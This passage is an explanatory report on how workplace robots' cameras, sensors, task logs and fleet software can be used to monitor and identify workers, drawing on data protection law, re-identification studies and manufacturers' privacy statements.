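# Robot cameras and telemetry as a means of workplace surveillance

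## Workplace robots and the data they need

Mobile robots find their own way through workplaces they share with people, using cameras, laser scanners and depth sensors to measure the distance to surfaces around them. They also log telemetry, which is data about their own operation, including position, speed, tasks, waiting times, contacts and faults. Humanoid robots, which have a roughly human shape so they can work in spaces and with tools made for people, carry much the same equipment. Because these robots work around people, their data also show who was there, how fast the job went and who stood next to whom. An employer who buys a robot to move boxes therefore also gets a possible means of watching staff, even if no one plans to use it that way.

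### The machines and their numbers

The largest group moves goods. A transport robot carries shelves, bins or pallets. A picking-assist robot drives to a shelf, waits while a worker loads the ordered items, and drives on to the next. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) reports that 117,500 transport and logistics robots were sold worldwide in 2025, 21% more than in 2024. They made up 47% of sales of professional service robots, the industry's term for robots that do commercial work other than manufacturing. The number in daily use is higher, since these figures cover only one year's sales. In its figures for 2024, the federation named indoor transport in areas without public traffic as the most important use, so the people around these robots are mostly employees.

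Cleaning robots, chiefly floor scrubbers, came third in 2025, behind hospitality robots. The federation counted more than 25,000 of them in 2024, according to *Service robots see global growth boom* (2026) in the trade newsletter Cleanzine. Inspection robots, which patrol plants to read gauges and look for leaks or overheating parts, are harder to count. Sales of search, rescue and security robots, a related group, were about 3,100 units in 2024.

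Collaborative arms, or cobots, are robot arms that work next to a person without heavy fencing. The International Federation of Robotics reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that factories had five million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year. Cobots made up nearly 12% of installations in 2024, which works out at roughly 65,000 arms, according to Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026*, a secondary overview that draws on the federation's data.

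Humanoids get most of the attention, but estimates of how many are shipped vary widely. The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipped in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), while the federation, which included only models taller than 140 cm, counted about 7,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) collects estimates for the first half of 2026 that range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. In the newest count, the market researcher Counterpoint put shipments at over 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Shops, theme parks and public venues accounted for most of the growth.

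Few of these humanoids work in factories. Counterpoint Research (2026) put shipments at just over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, with more than 60% going to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Service and guidance took about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehousing 5%. Manufacturing and warehousing together therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months, while transport robots sell at a rate of nearly 60,000 per half-year. Most workers who encounter a robot in late 2026 will encounter a low platform on wheels. Humanoids still deserve separate treatment, partly because many depend on teleoperation, in which a remote person controls the robot and sees the workplace through its cameras.

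The number of workplaces affected is less certain. In 2022, about one in five large companies in the EU used industrial robots and one in ten used service robots, according to *Human–robot interaction* (Riso and Adascalitei, 2024), a study for Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions. Smaller firms used them much less. These figures predate the recent growth in sales.

### Why a robot among people has to detect them

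A cage keeps people away from a conventional industrial robot while it moves, so the robot needs no information about them. Without a cage, the robot has to detect people to avoid injuring them. A cobot brakes when a hand enters its workspace, and a transport robot steers around a person in the aisle. The law firm CMS points out in *Data protection and Physical AI* that product safety law requires this kind of risk management, and concludes that an operator cannot treat perception as an optional feature and switch it off.

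Mobile robots also need sensors to navigate. Many build a map of the building while working out where they are on it, a technique called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). The robot continuously compares its current sensor readings with the map, corrects its estimate of its position, looks for obstacles that the map does not contain, and plans the next stretch of its path. These obstacles include people, who are difficult to plan around because they change direction without notice.

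The older way of keeping people safe required very little data. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across the area in front of the machine and times the reflections to measure distances. The installer defines a zone called the protective field, and the scanner sends a stop signal if something appears inside it. The scanner's output is essentially a single bit, which CMS renders as "protective field violated". The signal is the same for a forklift, a dropped box or a person, and it does not distinguish one worker from another. Nobody could compute a pick rate from it without other data.

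Cameras and depth sensors first produce detailed images of everything and everyone nearby, and software then calculates from those images whether to brake. They can detect a tabletop or an outstretched arm that a scanner measuring one horizontal slice at shin height would miss. A humanoid also needs images to identify a part and determine how it is lying before picking it up. Some new humanoids run on models that turn camera images and spoken commands directly into movement, which is why CMS calls the camera, not the gripper, the most important component of such a machine. Employees also train these robots by demonstrating tasks in front of the camera, and recordings from daily operation may later go back to the manufacturer as training material.

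CMS concludes that a robot needs more information about people as it works nearer to them. This is true of their position and posture, but much less so of their identity. To avoid hitting someone, a robot needs to know that a person is two metres ahead and walking left. It does not need the person's name, and it seldom needs the image once the person has passed. Stored images mostly serve other purposes, such as finding faults, investigating accidents and training software. Some of these purposes are legitimate, and the law may even require certain records. But safety justifies sensing people far more easily than storing images of them, so a buyer who is told that "the robot needs it for safety" should ask whether this refers to the sensing or the storage.

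### How a robot differs from a fixed camera

Many workplaces already have cameras on the ceiling, and it is fair to ask what a robot adds. Three things, of unequal weight.

A robot's camera moves into places that nobody chose to film. With a fixed camera, someone decided where to mount it and which way to point it. The employer can mark its field of view on a floor plan and put up a sign, and a worker can learn that the break room door lies outside it. A robot's field of view changes with every job, and a detour around a blocked aisle may lead past the first-aid room or the desk where a shop steward is talking to a colleague. CMS describes how robots have left closed cells, which only trained staff could enter, for spaces they share with people who have had no training and given no consent. A single robot films a spot only while passing, whereas a ceiling camera can cover it for a whole shift,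 but this advantage is smaller in a large fleet because another robot soon follows.

A workplace robot stands beside the worker during the task, while a ceiling camera may look down on the tops of heads from several metres away. A picking-assist robot waits within arm's reach, facing the person who loads it, until the loading is done. A cobot stays close all day, and colleagues become "permanent data sources", in the words of CMS. At that range, the sensors can pick up hands, posture and hesitation that a distant camera would not show clearly.

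The most important difference between a robot's log and ceiling camera footage is that the log is linked to a task record. Suppose a picking-assist robot reaches shelf 14 at 10:02:10, the worker confirms the pick at 10:03:25, and the robot leaves. The software that runs the fleet needs those times to plan the next trip. It also records the order, item and shelf. If the worker has logged in to the robot or a handheld scanner, the software can add a name, and the 75 seconds become a measure of that person's speed. The log already holds this number in a form that can be sorted. A ceiling camera can in principle yield the same number, but someone has to watch the footage or run software over it, then match the result with the order system.

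A worker indicator is a figure computed from logs to describe one worker's activity, such as idle time or pick rate. Producing one does not require a camera. CMS notes that fleet data from a mobile robot inevitably also map employees' routes and cycle times. An agreement that deals only with video would therefore leave the most convenient monitoring data unregulated.

The log records the 75-second interval but not the reason for it. The worker may have been slow, the item may have been missing, or a colleague may have asked for help. A manager who treats the interval as a measure of effort is making an inference that the robot's data alone do not support.

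### The terms of data protection law

In the European Union, the main law on such data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It does not mention robots, but Riso and Adascalitei consider it crucial for those that work closely with people, because these machines inevitably capture data about workers and their activities, directly or indirectly. The same few GDPR concepts come up whenever employers, unions and manufacturers argue about a robot.

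Personal data is any information relating to a person who is identified or can reasonably be identified, even if it doesn't include a name. A log entry that places a robot at shelf 14 at 10:02 is personal data about the picker if the shift roster shows who was working there.

Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect data for specific, stated purposes and must not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. A company that records robot positions to prevent collisions cannot start using those records to rank workers merely because it already has them.

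Under data minimisation, an organisation may process only the data that its purpose requires. CMS argues that this principle cannot rule out cameras on a robot that works among people, but governs which data the robot processes, at what resolution, for how long, on which computer, and whether as a raw image or as an abstract result such as "person ahead".

Storage limitation means that an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. A robot needs an image for steering around a pallet only briefly, while the organisation may need a recording of a collision until the investigation ends.

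The controller decides why and how data are used, and the processor handles data on the controller's behalf. With a workplace robot, the employer is typically the controller, and a manufacturer that runs the fleet's cloud service is its processor. CMS explains that a manufacturer that uses the recordings for its own purposes, such as training its next model, becomes a controller itself and takes on a controller's duties.

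Secondary use is the use of data for a purpose other than the one for which it was collected. It can be lawful and can benefit workers, as when an employer uses near-miss data to redesign a dangerous crossing. The data may also feed algorithmic management, which is the use of software to assign, measure, evaluate or discipline work. The International Labour Organization's definition, cited by Riso and Adascalitei, more broadly covers any computer-programmed procedure that coordinates labour in an organisation. Under that definition, a picking-assist fleet involves algorithmic management from its first day, because its software determines where the next pick takes place and so where the worker goes. Using software for evaluation or discipline requires a further decision by the employer.

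### When safety data become monitoring

Workers' organisations already see a risk that employers will use robots for surveillance. In AK Europa's *Der Aufstieg der Roboter* (2026), a policy brief on humanoids and related technologies, the Austrian Chamber of Labour demands that employers not misuse these technologies to increase pressure and surveillance through AI-driven efficiency analysis. It also wants employees to have stronger co-determination rights when employers introduce robots.

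Some evidence supports the worry, though it is not specific to cameras or logs. Riso and Adascalitei report that, in survey data from the EU's workplace safety agency, working with robots is associated with more surveillance, more intense work and less autonomy. This association does not show whether the robots brought the surveillance or whether companies that monitor closely are also the ones that buy robots. The case studies in the same report suggest that the harm comes from management choices and the organisation of work rather than from the technology itself.

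If that is correct, two employers could run the same robot with the same sensors, and only one of them would be monitoring its workers. It then matters when data that a robot needs for safety and navigation become a tool for monitoring the people around it, and what prevents that. Legal limits on use, agreements that workers can enforce, and robots that never store the data are more promising safeguards than an employer's good intentions at the time of purchase, because a later manager could use stored logs to monitor workers.

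## Listing what a robot records about workers

Judging whether a robot monitors workers requires knowing what it records, and sales material rarely provides this in a usable form. CMS recommends an inventory for each type of robot at each site, because customers configure the same model differently. It should list what every sensor captures, whether anyone could recognise a person from the data, where the data are processed and stored, how long they are kept, and who has access. For example, an administrator of Spot, a four-legged inspection robot, can switch off a setting called "Log Images". According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, the service logs used for fault diagnosis may contain images and sound unless that setting was off at the time.

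Each entry should also state how often the sensor measures and how often the robot saves or sends a reading, because these rates can differ greatly. In Agility Robotics' *EXPLAINED* (2025), the technology chief of the company, which makes the humanoid Digit, puts low-level control data, such as forces and foot positions, at perhaps 100 or 1,000 readings per second. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes intercepted telemetry from another humanoid, the Unitree G1, which reported its state every 300 seconds in messages of about 4.5 kilobytes. The messages contained joint positions, battery readings, the robot's tilt and a list of running software. A joint sensor taking 1,000 readings per second would produce 300,000 between messages. "Joint data" in an inventory could mean either record, and only the more frequent one would show how a worker's hand moved while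 guiding the arm.

### From the camera to the full log

Colour cameras capture the most information about workers. The G1's camera delivers 15 images per second at 1920 × 1080 pixels, which at arm's length is enough to show a face, a pair of hands and people talking in the background. How long the robot keeps an image is important for this inventory. According to ANYbotics' *Robot Data Policy* (2023), the inspection robot ANYmal discards most of its sensor data immediately, but stores or transmits some, including maps, ordinary and thermal images, video and audio.

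A depth camera measures the distance to each point in its picture. It captures a person's outline, height, posture and reach, but no colour or legible text. LiDAR, or laser distance scanning, can produce a point cloud, a set of measured points in space. In *MMGait*, a study of recognising people by their walk, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) took 10 readings per second with each sensor. Their depth camera had a range of 10 metres and their LiDAR a range of 100. The LiDAR had 128 beams, so it captured whole bodies, whereas a safety scanner that sweeps one slice at shin height captures only legs. The inventory should therefore include the number of beams and the height of the scanner for each LiDAR entry.

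Microphones are easy to overlook because many robots do not need them. Mayoral-Vilches found that voice software on the G1 captured sound continuously from two microphones, with no light or tone to alert people nearby. Capturing sound does not necessarily mean that the robot stores it or sends it elsewhere. A companion paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), acknowledges that the limited inspection of the telemetry could not confirm that the audio and video channels were used for surveillance. A constant video stream to the telemetry servers also seems unlikely, because they received only about 215 kilobytes in ten minutes. If a robot has no microphone, the inventory should state "none", because a blank line may only mean that nobody checked.

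Force and touch sensors record contact, including contact with a person. On a cobot, a reading can document an injury, but it can also show that someone pushed the arm aside impatiently. Joint encoders measure the angles of the robot's joints. CMS points out that they also record an employee's movements when the employee guides the arm by hand to teach it a task. A saved teaching session can therefore show where that person hesitated or corrected a movement.

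Location and task data are often the most useful data for measuring work, though they look the most harmless. *What to look for in AMR Debug Logs* (Lyons, 2023) explains how to read the debug files of Omron's mobile robots. These files record the robot's position and heading, its status, changes to its job queue, failed tasks, and commands from other systems, usually with the sender's network address. Customers can switch on further data logging and set the interval. The robot's position is also the position of any worker loading it. If someone cancels a job from a personal workstation, the network address may be traceable to that person as well.

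Fleet software turns such entries into statistics. MiR (2023), a maker of transport robots, introduced dashboards for mission durations, completion rates and the time missions wait in the queue, and let customers relate mission schedules to the robots' idle times. These figures all describe robots, but when a robot stands idle because nobody has loaded it yet, its idle time also measures how long a person took.

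The fault log needs its own line in the list. One message that Lyons lists, "Obstacles inside robot radius", means that the robot cannot move because something is too close. If the obstacle was a worker, the entry shows when the worker was there and, combined with the position data, where. Spot's usage statistics, which Boston Dynamics calls performance metrics, include collisions and falls as safety-related events. These records can help prevent accidents, but a manager can also use them to look for someone to blame.

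A full sensor log, which engineers often call a rosbag, contains everything the sensors produced over a period. CMS regards such logs as indispensable for finding faults, and also as a comprehensive record of the site. Clearpath Robotics explains in *Execution Logger*, a manual page for outdoor robots, that starting a mission usually creates a log automatically, with locations, events and any associated images, video or sound.

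Some robots keep logs that their owners cannot read. According to Boston Dynamics' *Stretch Privacy Notice*, the service logs of Stretch, a warehouse robot that handles boxes, contain raw sensor data and possibly images. The robot automatically sends these logs to Boston Dynamics whenever it has an internet connection. They stay encrypted until the company's technicians examine them, so the customer cannot inspect them. An employer listing what Stretch records therefore has to ask Boston Dynamics what a typical log contains.

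### A log without names

A hypothetical warehouse shows why deleting names achieves so little. It has 120 workers and 20 mobile robots that help with picking. For every stop, the fleet software stores the robot's number, the shelf, the arrival time and when someone confirmed the pick, but no names or images.

According to one entry, robot 7 arrived at shelf C-14 at 10:02:10, and someone confirmed the pick at 10:02:48. The shift roster shows that 40 of the 120 workers were on duty at that time, and the staffing plan puts eight of them in zone C. Workers log in to a handheld scanner at the start of the shift. The order system shows which login confirmed an item from shelf C-14 at 10:02:48, which narrows the eight to one person.

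The roster, the staffing plan and the scanner login are ordinary business records, separate from the robot's data. An employer can truthfully say that "the robots store no names", but the log still consists of personal data. Erin Relford, a privacy engineer at Google, makes the general point in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that location, time and details of the environment can identify someone in combination even if none of them does so alone.

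Replacing names with numbers does not change this. If the log uses "worker 0417" throughout, anyone who identifies that worker at one stop has identified them at every other stop too. Such data are pseudonymised, meaning that they contain no names but other information can still tie them to a person. CMS adds that removing identifying details from a copy does not make it anonymous while the raw data still exist alongside it. Deleting the scanner logins would help more, since eight candidates would remain instead of one, but a supervisor who remembers who was working in that aisle could often identify the right one.

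The same matching works for a whole shift. Suppose it yields 240 stops for this worker, with an average of 38 seconds between the robot's arrival and the confirmation. That makes 240 × 38 = 9,120 seconds, or 2 hours 32 minutes, at the robot. If each stop is one pick, the worker picks about 95 items per hour at the robot and 32 per hour over 7.5 hours of working time. The remaining 4 hours 58 minutes lie outside the stops, an average of about 75 seconds per stop, and the timestamps show when the long gaps occurred.

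These figures are less precise than they look. The clock starts when the robot arrives, so the 38 seconds may include time the worker spent walking over from the previous shelf. If two robots wait for the same worker at once, the total counts some minutes twice. The log also doesn't record why a gap was long. Still, the employer could sort the eight workers in zone C by any of these numbers within minutes, without having installed a monitoring system.

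Nothing in the example so far requires a camera. If each robot had a camera like the G1's, and it faced the worker during every stop, the cameras would take 136,800 images of the worker in those 2 hours 32 minutes.

### Recognising people without a colour image

Depth and LiDAR data contain body outlines and gait patterns, which is why CMS rejects some manufacturers' argument that the data are anonymous because nobody can recognise a face in them. CMS calls this argument the "point cloud myth". Research from 2026 supports CMS, though there are limits to how far the results apply to a warehouse.

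Re-identification means deciding whether two recordings show the same person. Wang and colleagues recorded 725 volunteers who walked a star-shaped route past a set of sensors, so that each sensor captured them from ten angles. Everyone walked the route twice normally, once with a backpack and once in different clothes. The researchers trained their programs on 200 people and tested them on the other 525. One normal walk per person served as the reference, and each program matched the other walks against these references. Guessing would be correct about 0.2% of the time. The table shows how often each program's top match was the right person.

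| Sensor | Normal walk | With a backpack | In different clothes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colour camera | 99.7% | 99.1% | 60.7% |
| Depth camera | 95.1% | 91.0% | 70.3% |
| LiDAR point cloud | 97.0% | 94.8% | 76.6% |
| Radar point cloud | 39.5% | 31.6% | 28.3% |

Accuracy on a normal walk fell by less than five percentage points when depth or LiDAR sensors replaced the colour camera. After people changed clothes, depth and LiDAR outperformed the colour camera, probably because the program for colour images had relied partly on clothing. Radar was much less accurate.

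Results were more uneven in a competition on overhead cameras. *ICPR 2026 Competition on Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification* (Delécluse, Wannous and Guimas, 2026) reports results for 86 people who walked under four cameras, which recorded colour and depth at 15 images per second. Each camera had a person in view for only two to three seconds. With depth images alone, the best entry picked the right person first in 98.86% of cases, but the median entry did so in only 30.55%. With colour, the median was 91.92%.

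Depth images make recognition harder for most teams, and Delécluse and colleagues call depth "privacy-enhancing, but not automatically privacy-guaranteeing". The weak median result is little reassurance for an employer who stores depth recordings, because better software can work on old recordings. The risk depends on the best method available before someone deletes them. The same three researchers had already matched people from depth sequences alone, by body geometry and movement, in *Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Temporal Sequences with Transformer and Hungarian Optimization* (2026).

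The competition also tested whether a program could match colour recordings with depth recordings. The best entry was right in 99.84% of cases, but the median was only 8.79%. Wang and colleagues' program used outlines from a colour camera to identify people in depth images, and it found the right person 76.1% of the time when people walked normally. Footage from a workplace's existing ceiling camera could therefore serve as the reference for identifying people in a robot's depth recordings.

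None of these experiments used a robot in a workplace, so their results apply to one only by analogy. Recognizing people was easier in the laboratory in some ways, because the volunteers walked a set route past fixed sensors, whereas a robot moves and the people near it often stand still, bend down or disappear behind a shelf. The competition's test group was also small, and none of the experiments tested a single-slice safety scanner. The warehouse is easier in other ways, because the program in the invented example would choose among eight people in a zone, compared with 525 in the gait study, and a 38-second stop is far longer than the two or three seconds each camera had in the competition.

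Recognition also needs a reference recording with a name attached. In the warehouse, a scanner login at a single stop could supply the name, and a program could then look for the same person in places where nobody logs in, such as the corridor to the break room. An employer who only wants pick rates doesn't need this, because the task log already provides them. Gait and body shape matter more for identifying people without a login, such as cleaners and visitors, and for judging any promise that stored recordings are anonymous.

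Blurring faces has the same problem. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on protecting bystanders from smart-glasses cameras, describes how recognition systems use clothing, body shape, posture and gait, and how movement can still identify a person after software has changed their appearance. The paper also warns against testing such protection only with a standard recognition program. A program trained on the altered images may recognise people whom the standard one misses. A vendor that claims its blurring makes people unrecognisable should be able to say which kind of test it ran.

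### What manufacturers list and leave out

The German company idealworks makes the iw.hub, a transport robot for warehouses and logistics centres. The company's *Data Privacy Statement* lists camera images as the only personal data the robot collects. The images stay on the robot for up to 30 days and then in cloud storage for up to another 30. Software in the cloud detects people and blacks them out, a second pass checks the result, and the system deletes any image in which a person still appears. idealworks uses the remaining images to train its navigation software.

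This is more thorough than blurring faces, and the time limits are clear. But a blackened figure may keep its outline, and Wang and colleagues identified 98.5% of normal walkers from sequences of silhouettes. idealworks reduces that risk by deleting the exact time and place of each picture, details that it says might help to identify someone. Without them, a walking sequence is hard to reassemble.

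That explanation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the statement. If time and place can help identify a person in a blackened picture, they can do the same in a task log, which consists mostly of times and places. Yet idealworks does not mention task logs, the robot's location or its maps. It also describes depth images and LiDAR data as "non-human-readable" and therefore non-personal. The programs in the gait study could read point clouds, so human readability is the wrong test. A buyer who copied this statement into an inventory would list only camera images and omit all the data that made the invented worker measurable.

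In its FAQ, Nilfisk says that the SC60, a self-driving floor-cleaning machine that runs on Brain Corp software, records speed, distance travelled, usage, cleaning schedule, site identifiers and safety measurements. When the machine gets stuck, it may send camera images to Brain Corp so that someone there can help remotely. These images carry the time, date and name of the customer's site, and the software blurs faces irreversibly. Other data stay on a disk that the machine overwrites about every 30 days in normal use.

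Nilfisk calls all of the machine's data "operational in nature", and Brain Corp treats only account details, such as names, passwords and phone numbers, as personal data. But if a single cleaner looks after the machine on the night shift, the start time and usage record show when that person began and how long the machine then stood still. The site name and date also narrow down who is in a blurred image. Nilfisk also mentions "teach and repeat", in which someone drives a route once and the machine repeats it, but does not explain how long the taught route is stored.

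Other companies differ in what they list. Hako's *Data processing of mobile cleaning robots* lists images and video without sound or metadata, and leaves out LiDAR, maps, location and task logs. However, the notice concerns recordings for developing Hako's software and may not be meant as a full list. ANYbotics names maps, video and audio among the data that ANYmal stores or transmits, but commits to collecting no personal data. Both statements can be true only if no recognisable worker comes into view or speaks near the robot. Cognite's *Humanoid Robot Demonstration Privacy Notice*, for a robot shown at events, describes both "persistent records of all autonomous activities and sensor telemetry" and a default of keeping no information that identifies people.

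Of these companies, Boston Dynamics gives the most complete list of what its robot records, in its disclosures about Spot. The list includes map data, collisions, faults and, for its fleet software Orbit, usernames and user permissions. The company states that performance metrics for Stretch, which include counts of cases picked and faults, contain no personal information. But when one employee supervises a Stretch robot for a whole shift, those counts also describe that employee's work.

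Manufacturers' labels for the data therefore matter less than the lists of what the robot records. Manufacturers tend to sort data by type, separating images from operational data, but the legal question is whether the data relate to an identifiable person. The answer depends on rosters and logins that the manufacturer has never had access to, so only the employer can complete that part of the inventory.

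### The inventory as a table

The rates below come from the named products and studies. Where an entry in the storage column doesn't name a product, it gives the usual place to look, so the operator has to check the actual robot.

| Source | What it records | Rate | Storage | What it can reveal about a worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | People and surroundings | 15 images per second on the G1 | Working memory; up to 30 days on the iw.hub | Identity, hand movements, pace, company |
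| Depth camera | Distance to each point in view | 10 to 15 images per second in the recognition studies | Working memory, unless a log saves it | Build, posture, reach; identity by comparison |
| LiDAR | One slice or a full point cloud | 10 readings per second in the gait study | Working memory, maps, full sensor log | Presence and path; gait if there are many beams |
| Microphone | Speech and machine noise | Continuous on the G1 | Internal audio stream on the G1; service logs on Spot | Voice and content of conversations |
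| Force and touch sensors | Contact and pressure | About 100 to 1,000 readings per second at Agility | Robot controller; fault log after a contact | Injuries, near misses, rough handling |
| Joint encoders | Angles of the robot's joints | Every 300 seconds in the G1's telemetry; far more often in its controller | Controller, taught programs, telemetry | Hand movements while teaching the robot |
| Location | Position and heading | Adjustable on Omron robots | Debug files, fleet software | Where the person beside the robot was |
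| Task log | Jobs, arrivals, confirmations, waiting times | One entry per event | Fleet software | Pick rate, gaps, breaks |
| Fault log | Blocked paths, collisions, failed tasks | One entry per event | Debug files, service logs | Who stood in the way; mistakes and accidents |
| Full sensor log | Output of all sensors | Each sensor's own rate | Robot's disk; manufacturer's servers after upload | Almost everything above, in one file |
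| Maps and saved routes | Walls, fixtures, paths, detours | When someone maps the site or the robot first drives a route | Robot, fleet software | The places that coordinates refer to |
| Remote support view | Live camera picture | During a support session | Possibly none | Whatever the worker does while someone watches |

Operators who list what a robot records are most likely to leave out debug logs, remote support views and maps. Debug logs are left out because people think of them as a technician's tool and not as part of the product. But the Omron debug file that Lyons describes is a single archive labelled with the robot's name and the date. It contains both the position log and the map, so anyone who receives it can trace the robot's path through the building.

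During a remote support session, a stranger can see the worker in front of the robot's camera. The session may leave no file, so a list of stored data could omit it. The inventory should note who can open such a view, whether the robot signals that someone is watching, and whether the system saves images.

A robot's map looks like a drawing of the building, with no people in it. It mainly gives meaning to other data, so that a pair of coordinates becomes "outside the first-aid room". It can also preserve traces of a particular moment. Mobile Industrial Robots' *Robot interface Reference Guide* (2021) explains that a robot saves the path it calculates on its first trip between two positions and uses it again on later trips. If something stood in the way then, the detour can remain in the saved path until someone deletes the path or changes one of the positions. An "obstacle history" setting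 also determines whether the robot keeps track of obstacles that are no longer in its cameras' view.

An employer or works council can check the finished inventory by running one robot for an ordinary shift, exporting its debug file, and searching it for positions, job updates and network addresses, using the keywords Lyons gives for Omron robots. They can then pick ten stops from the task log and try to identify the worker at each from the roster and scanner logins. If the manufacturer encrypts the logs, as Boston Dynamics does with Stretch, the buyer needs a written description of their contents before the robot starts work.

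## Tracing who receives the data and what else it is used for

Finding out who receives a robot's data can be hard even for a specialist. In Brookings' *When robots are everywhere, what happens to the data they collect?*, the security researcher Brittany Postnikoff describes encountering a guide robot at Incheon airport in South Korea in 2019. A passenger scanned her boarding pass on the robot's back, and elsewhere in the airport people let such robots photograph them and gave an email address to get a copy. Postnikoff searched the websites of the airport and of LG, the robot's developer, but found no privacy policy for the robot and could not tell which of the two was responsible for the data.

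A worker standing next to a warehouse robot is in much the same position, though the employer can at least read its contracts. The data can go to supervisors, someone investigating a particular worker, the manufacturer, remote staff, and outsiders such as the police or intruders. The evidence is much better for supervisors and manufacturers than for the others, and most of it comes from companies that sell the robots.

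### Supervisors' dashboards

Locus Robotics, an American company, makes robots that help warehouse workers pick orders. *Locus View & Reporting* describes the company's reporting software, whose live figures include "Worker Productivity" as well as units and picks per hour. One map shows the current positions of robots, picks and "associates", the industry's word for warehouse staff. Another screen shows current and past work rates for robots and associates, and supervisors can download and share reports. Elsewhere in its marketing, the company promises figures on "individual worker performance".

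In the hypothetical warehouse, the employer had to combine a roster, a staffing plan and scanner logins to work out one person's pick rate. Locus offers software that provides such figures directly. It says the software helps supervisors plan and send people where there is work. This is plausible, since a supervisor who can see a crowded aisle can move someone out of it, but those tasks do not obviously require each person's past rates.

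*Gamification*, a 2022 product description from Locus Robotics, covers software that shows workers their own performance and targets on the robot's screen while they pick. It also gives managers leader boards, with which they can "monitor and coach worker performance". Locus presents this as motivation through friendly competition and recognition, and some people do like to know how they are doing. But to coach individuals, managers must know which worker each number belongs to.

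Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2024) describe how such a system could work in a Canadian patent owned by Locus. The robot parks at a shelf, and a sensor identifies the worker who comes to load it. The robot collects data on that worker's performance and sends it to the warehouse management system, which compares it with a target and returns the result. The robot's screen then shows a meter, a badge or a ranking. The ranking can use pick rate, the average time between picks or consecutive days of attendance. The robot may identify the worker by reading an ID tag, but the patent also claims face images, voiceprints, retinal patterns and fingerprints. The inventors say they aim to counter boredom, fatigue and mistakes made in haste.

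A patent shows what a company wanted to protect, and its robots may do much less, but at least one form of tag reading is in use. Automated Warehouse's *Warehouse safety can improve with automation, says Locus Robotics* reports that a robot's display changes language when a worker wearing a Bluetooth tag approaches. The feature is considerate and doesn't involve face recognition, but if the tag has its own number, the same signal could link a stop to a person without the roster. Anyone assessing a Locus fleet should ask whether the system stores that number and which reports use it.

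Locus's rival 6 River Systems makes a picking-assist robot called Chuck. Its sales report *Driving value and fulfillment flexibility* (2021) advertises dashboards with "detailed insights into labor and equipment utilization". The company says that workers who set their own pace travel half as fast on average as those who follow Chuck, and that their speed varies too much during the day for managers to plan around it. Chuck's software also chooses each worker's next assignment, whereas workers using other makers' robots choose their own.

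In the company's case study, a customer that replaced handcarts with Chuck went from 40 to 141 order lines per worker per hour and needed 72% fewer pickers. The vendor chose this example to sell robots, so other warehouses may gain less. Still, the example suggests that a robot can speed up work without anyone ranking workers, because they walk at the robot's speed even if a supervisor never opens the dashboard.

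George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports on an analysis of thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. Those who worked alongside robots called the job "not physically exhausting", but they reported much higher targets, in some cases two to three times the pick rate expected in buildings without robots. Part of that increase is to be expected when robots take over the walking. The posts are not evidence that Amazon used data from the robots to set the targets, since it also collects data from workers' handheld scanners.

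### Investigations of individual workers

Unlike a dashboard, which covers everyone on the shift, an investigation starts with one person and searches stored footage or logs to find out what that person did. A brief search found no cases in which an employer disciplined a worker on the basis of footage or telemetry from a workplace robot, but it was too limited to establish that none exist. Disciplinary meetings seldom leave public documents, and a warning letter about someone's pick rate may not mention that a robot supplied the timestamps.

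The public record shows that managers could use robot data to discipline workers, although it contains no documented case of this. Locus's customers can look up current and past work rates, and Locus recommends that managers use performance figures to coach people. It would be surprising if no manager had ever raised a bad figure with the worker concerned, but a documented disciplinary case would also need an identifiable incident, a decision such as a warning or dismissal, and robot data among the evidence for it. The lack of such a case is not very reassuring, because managers can already look up the figures whenever they want them.

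Companies say they go back to stored data mainly to investigate accidents, investigate theft and improve processes. After an accident, a recording can show whether the robot or the forklift moved first, and Spot's records of collisions and falls could help with that. In the Los Angeles theft case described below, people tried to steal the robot itself. 6 River Systems says that it searches task data for "performance improvement opportunities".

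These purposes need different data. An accident investigation needs a few minutes of data from around a known event, including who was there. Process improvement may need months of task data, but usually no names. Neither requires an archive that lets a manager look up any worker on any day, so a company that keeps one should have to give another reason for it. Whether the law allows the change of purpose is a separate question.

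### Product improvement and model training

Manufacturers advertise that they learn from their customers' operations. Locus Robotics runs its fleet with an AI system that has learned from "billions of fulfillment interactions", according to the company's *LocusIntelligence*. The company reports more than 22,000 robots at over 360 sites and more than 8 billion completed tasks. Customers receive the resulting improvements over the air as part of their subscription.

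Locus presents its reuse of data from workplace robots as a selling point, but does not explain in its marketing what an "interaction" contains. When a person loads the robot, the record presumably includes an arrival time and a confirmation time, as in the invented warehouse, though Locus may remove the worker's number before using the record for training. A buyer should get written answers on what an interaction contains, whether worker numbers are removed, and whether the training data includes camera images.

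The data team at 6 River Systems "analyzes all assignments and tasks" and uses the findings to update the software at customer sites, where productivity rose by an average of 10% in 2019. The software got better at predicting where and when a worker would need a robot. The trip from the meeting point to the first pick took more than 22% less time, and the robots became 4.6% faster, which the company says did not compromise safety.

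None of this requires identifying anyone, and shorter walks are welcome. But if workers follow the robot, they also have to walk faster when it speeds up. Data from people in one warehouse then helps set the pace for people in another, and neither group is likely to know it. An agreement that only bans reports on named individuals would not cover this reuse.

Images carry a further risk because people often have to view and label them before software can learn from them. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that contractors in Venezuela had shared private pictures taken by test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner in closed social media groups. One showed a woman on the toilet. iRobot had sent the images to Scale AI, a company that hires people to label data. iRobot said that the robots were modified development units never sold to consumers, and that the people who took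 them home had agreed in writing to the recording.

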